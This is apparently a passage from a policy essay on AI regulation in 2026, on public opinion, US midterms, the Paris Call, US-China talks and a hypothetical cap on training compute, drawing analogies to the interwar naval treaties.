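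Trump's statements then became more accommodating. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

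The dates could fit Trump adjusting to an unpopular position around an election, but they would fit equally well if he was listening to AI executives or his own advisers. Historians can check Harding's motives against his private remarks to Hughes and Denby, but nobody outside the White House yet has comparable evidence about Trump. Trump has also changed his position much more on whether AI is dangerous than on whether the government should regulate it.

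### The midterm elections and Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the victories at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

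In an exit poll for NBC, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. This need not contradict Hashim, because the question combined two issues, and a voter can call an issue important and still choose his usual party. The local results are clearer, since voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures about data centres. During the campaign, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. Opposition to data centres was already widespread in March, so these candidates were mostly following public opinion while trying to benefit from it.

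Some legislators used the fear of catastrophe more directly. On 16 September, in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing and said "we need to pump the brakes". After the elections, the Massachusetts Democratic congresswoman Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. She had introduced an AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte well before the election. Judging by the dates, she was mobilizing support for terms she had already chosen, although the polls suggest that she was following the public on the need for some kind of rules.

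Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but none had become law. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027. If Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate, they will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Any domestic limit would also need Trump's signature.

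### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Governments elsewhere have mostly made declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

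A declaration this loose hardly needs ratification, and it lets a government show worried voters that it is doing something. That may have been part of its appeal, but no one can tell from the signatures alone whether ministers were following public demand, trying to create it, or acting for other reasons.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Guterres has no voters of his own and no legislature to ratify an agreement, so he can only try to mobilize other leaders' publics, a tactic that rarely won concessions in the naval talks. He may provoke less backlash than a rival government would, since he is not asking for an advantage over anyone.

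### Using opinion in talks between Washington and Beijing

Several American specialists advise against seeking a formal treaty. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating over them, and note that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls (American restrictions on selling advanced technology abroad).

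A president who wanted a treaty could use the polls to justify overruling such advice, along with objections from companies and defence officials. The September figures would help, especially the low priority people gave to competing with China. But the current president is one of the sceptics, so public pressure would have to change his mind or influence him through Congress.

Tying their own hands would be easier for American negotiators, who could truthfully say that the Senate would reject any treaty without inspections. A treaty needs 67 votes, so even with 56 Democrats in favour, eleven Republicans would have to join them. But the same polls could undermine this position. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Chinese negotiators can read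 those numbers, and may conclude that the Americans need an agreement badly enough to make concessions for it.

An American appeal to the Chinese public would have to get past censors, and officials in Beijing would probably treat it as interference. The Chinese government could reach Americans much more easily, for example by offering a pause and citing American polls in support. That could easily cause a backlash, which would first hurt the Americans who already favour a slowdown, because they would have to spend their time denying that they were helping China.

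The easiest tactic would be to make an offer and blame the other side for refusing it. Each government has reason to suspect the other of this. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) notes that neither can easily call for restraint in AI-assisted hacking while both are testing what the best models can do in an attack. An offer would be more convincing if the country making it gave something up before the other had answered.

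### A public offer to limit training runs

Suppose an American president makes such an offer on television. The president proposes that for one year no company in either country may begin a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Each government would admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres, and the United States would observe the limit alone for the first sixty days.

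At home, the offer would bind companies, which had not agreed to it. The president could begin with an executive order, but companies could challenge it in court and a successor could cancel it, so a lasting limit would need an act of Congress. The size of the concession would depend on what the companies had planned. If none of them meant to start a run that large within the year, the president would give up nothing, like a government cancelling warships it never expected to build. If several did, their investors would lobby to end the limit well before the sixtieth day.

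Inspectors would find it hard to enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a training run. If each chip performed roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 chips would reach it in about 290 days. Inspectors who visited only the largest sites could therefore miss a forbidden run at a smaller one, and even at the largest they would need to know what the chips had been computing for the past month. The limit would also weaken over time, because if better methods doubled what a company could get from each operation, a permitted run could train a model that would have needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the limit was set.

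Officials in Beijing would probably remember Bessent's remark about keeping the American lead. A pause that starts while the United States is ahead would keep it ahead, and Japanese admirals objected to a fixed naval ratio for the same reason. The Chinese might ask for looser export controls in return. The president, having already announced complete terms on television, would then have to trade something outside those terms, as Hughes did with the Pacific fortifications.

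Chinese leaders might respond better to an offer that treated the two countries as equals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the May summit promoted "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic. If a president told Beijing about the offer privately beforehand and borrowed some of that language, accepting it would be less embarrassing, though a leak could ruin the surprise at home.

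The plan could fail even if the speech were popular. Beijing might wait out the sixty days to see whether American voters would press for an extension without asking anything of China. If Beijing refused, members of Congress could cite the refusal as a reason to drop domestic limits too, much as the failure at Geneva in 1927 won votes for cruisers. If Beijing accepted, Congress might still not pass the necessary law, a case of involuntary defection. Chinese officials who had agreed under public American pressure could later be accused of weakness, as Hamaguchi was. Even an agreement that worked as written might shift the competition to many smaller training runs or to better methods, as the limit on battleships shifted it to cruisers.

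The president could avoid some of these failures by getting the law passed before making the speech. This would give up the surprise that helped Hughes, but Hughes was offering ships that his government owned. If a president announced a limit on private companies without the power to enforce it, the main result would be a fight with those companies.

### Companies instead of navies

Private ownership of AI also removes one of the best arguments for limits. Scrapping battleships saved taxpayers money, but limiting AI would save the public little and cost some companies a great deal. The nearest equivalent may be the hope of lower electricity bills, which could lead opponents of data centres to support an arms-control agreement. They might withdraw that support, however, once a government offered to keep their bills down some other way.

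Warships took years to build, and foreign naval officers could count their guns. Large data centres are also visible, but an outside observer cannot tell whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is a file that someone can copy. Battleships had few civilian uses, whereas the same AI model can help a programmer repair software and a spy break into it, so limits on AI would deprive the public of some useful things along with the dangerous ones.

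Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores their worries about AI, but officials may still consider those worries, and specialists and companies can advise officials. According to Gizmodo's *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi*, China has published frameworks that consider AI's effect on labour and its possible misuse in weapons, although their recommendations remain optional. Concern about jobs could therefore influence Chinese policy without a public campaign. An American speech would have little effect on this process, but meetings between scientists or technical officials, which Knopf would call transnational or transgovernmental ties, might have more.

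Companies also spend heavily to influence public opinion, as the shipbuilders did through William Shearer, but now they fund more than one side. In the 2026 elections, political committees concerned mainly with AI spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups that opposed strict regulation. Their backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other $44.4 million came from groups that favoured safety rules or campaigned against the industry. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of the safety side's fundraising network.

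Companies' allies can also pay for the appearance of a popular movement. The advocacy group Build American AI advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer found that it had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to collect them, roughly a dollar a name. Hughes's advisers had a similar problem with letters prompted by campaigns. Polls are a better guide than lists of supporters, but advertising can still influence what respondents have heard. A leader who claims that the public demands a policy may therefore be repeating a message that an interested company helped pay for.

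### Is it manipulation?

Some people would object to a leader frightening citizens to gain an advantage over a foreign government, even if it produced a good agreement, because it uses those citizens as a bargaining tool. Citizens have to live with the fear after the talks end, and they may neglect problems that affect them sooner. The tactic also works less well if the leader explains it, which usually suggests that something is wrong with it.

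The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a related complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad, human-like abilities. It writes that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments" and asks whose interests the focus on AGI serves. The institute is writing about AI debate in general, not diplomacy, but a president who spoke only of human extinction could push aside workers' concerns in the same way.

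The usual reply is that leaders in a democracy are supposed to persuade people. Suppose a president sincerely thinks that limits are necessary, gives the evidence, admits how uncertain it is, and says openly that public support would help in talks with China. Citizens can examine those reasons and reject them, so the president is no more manipulating them than a finance minister who argues for a tax. A president who played down a serious risk to protect a bargaining position would deserve more criticism.

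This reply defends open argument well, but it does not excuse everything a sincere leader might do. A president who sincerely wants a treaty could still quote the 81 percent who put safety first and leave out the 37 percent who would take risks to keep the American lead. He could talk about machines escaping control when his advisers were more worried about criminals. Hoover sincerely wanted naval limits but worked privately to quiet the peace groups.

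A fair check is whether the leader describes the danger the same way in cabinet meetings as on television, and whether he corrects supporters who exaggerate it. This check is harder to apply to AI than to battleships because experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that a president could pick the most frightening estimate without lying. Giving the full range of estimates would weaken the speech and perhaps the president's negotiating position, but voters would know what they were supporting.
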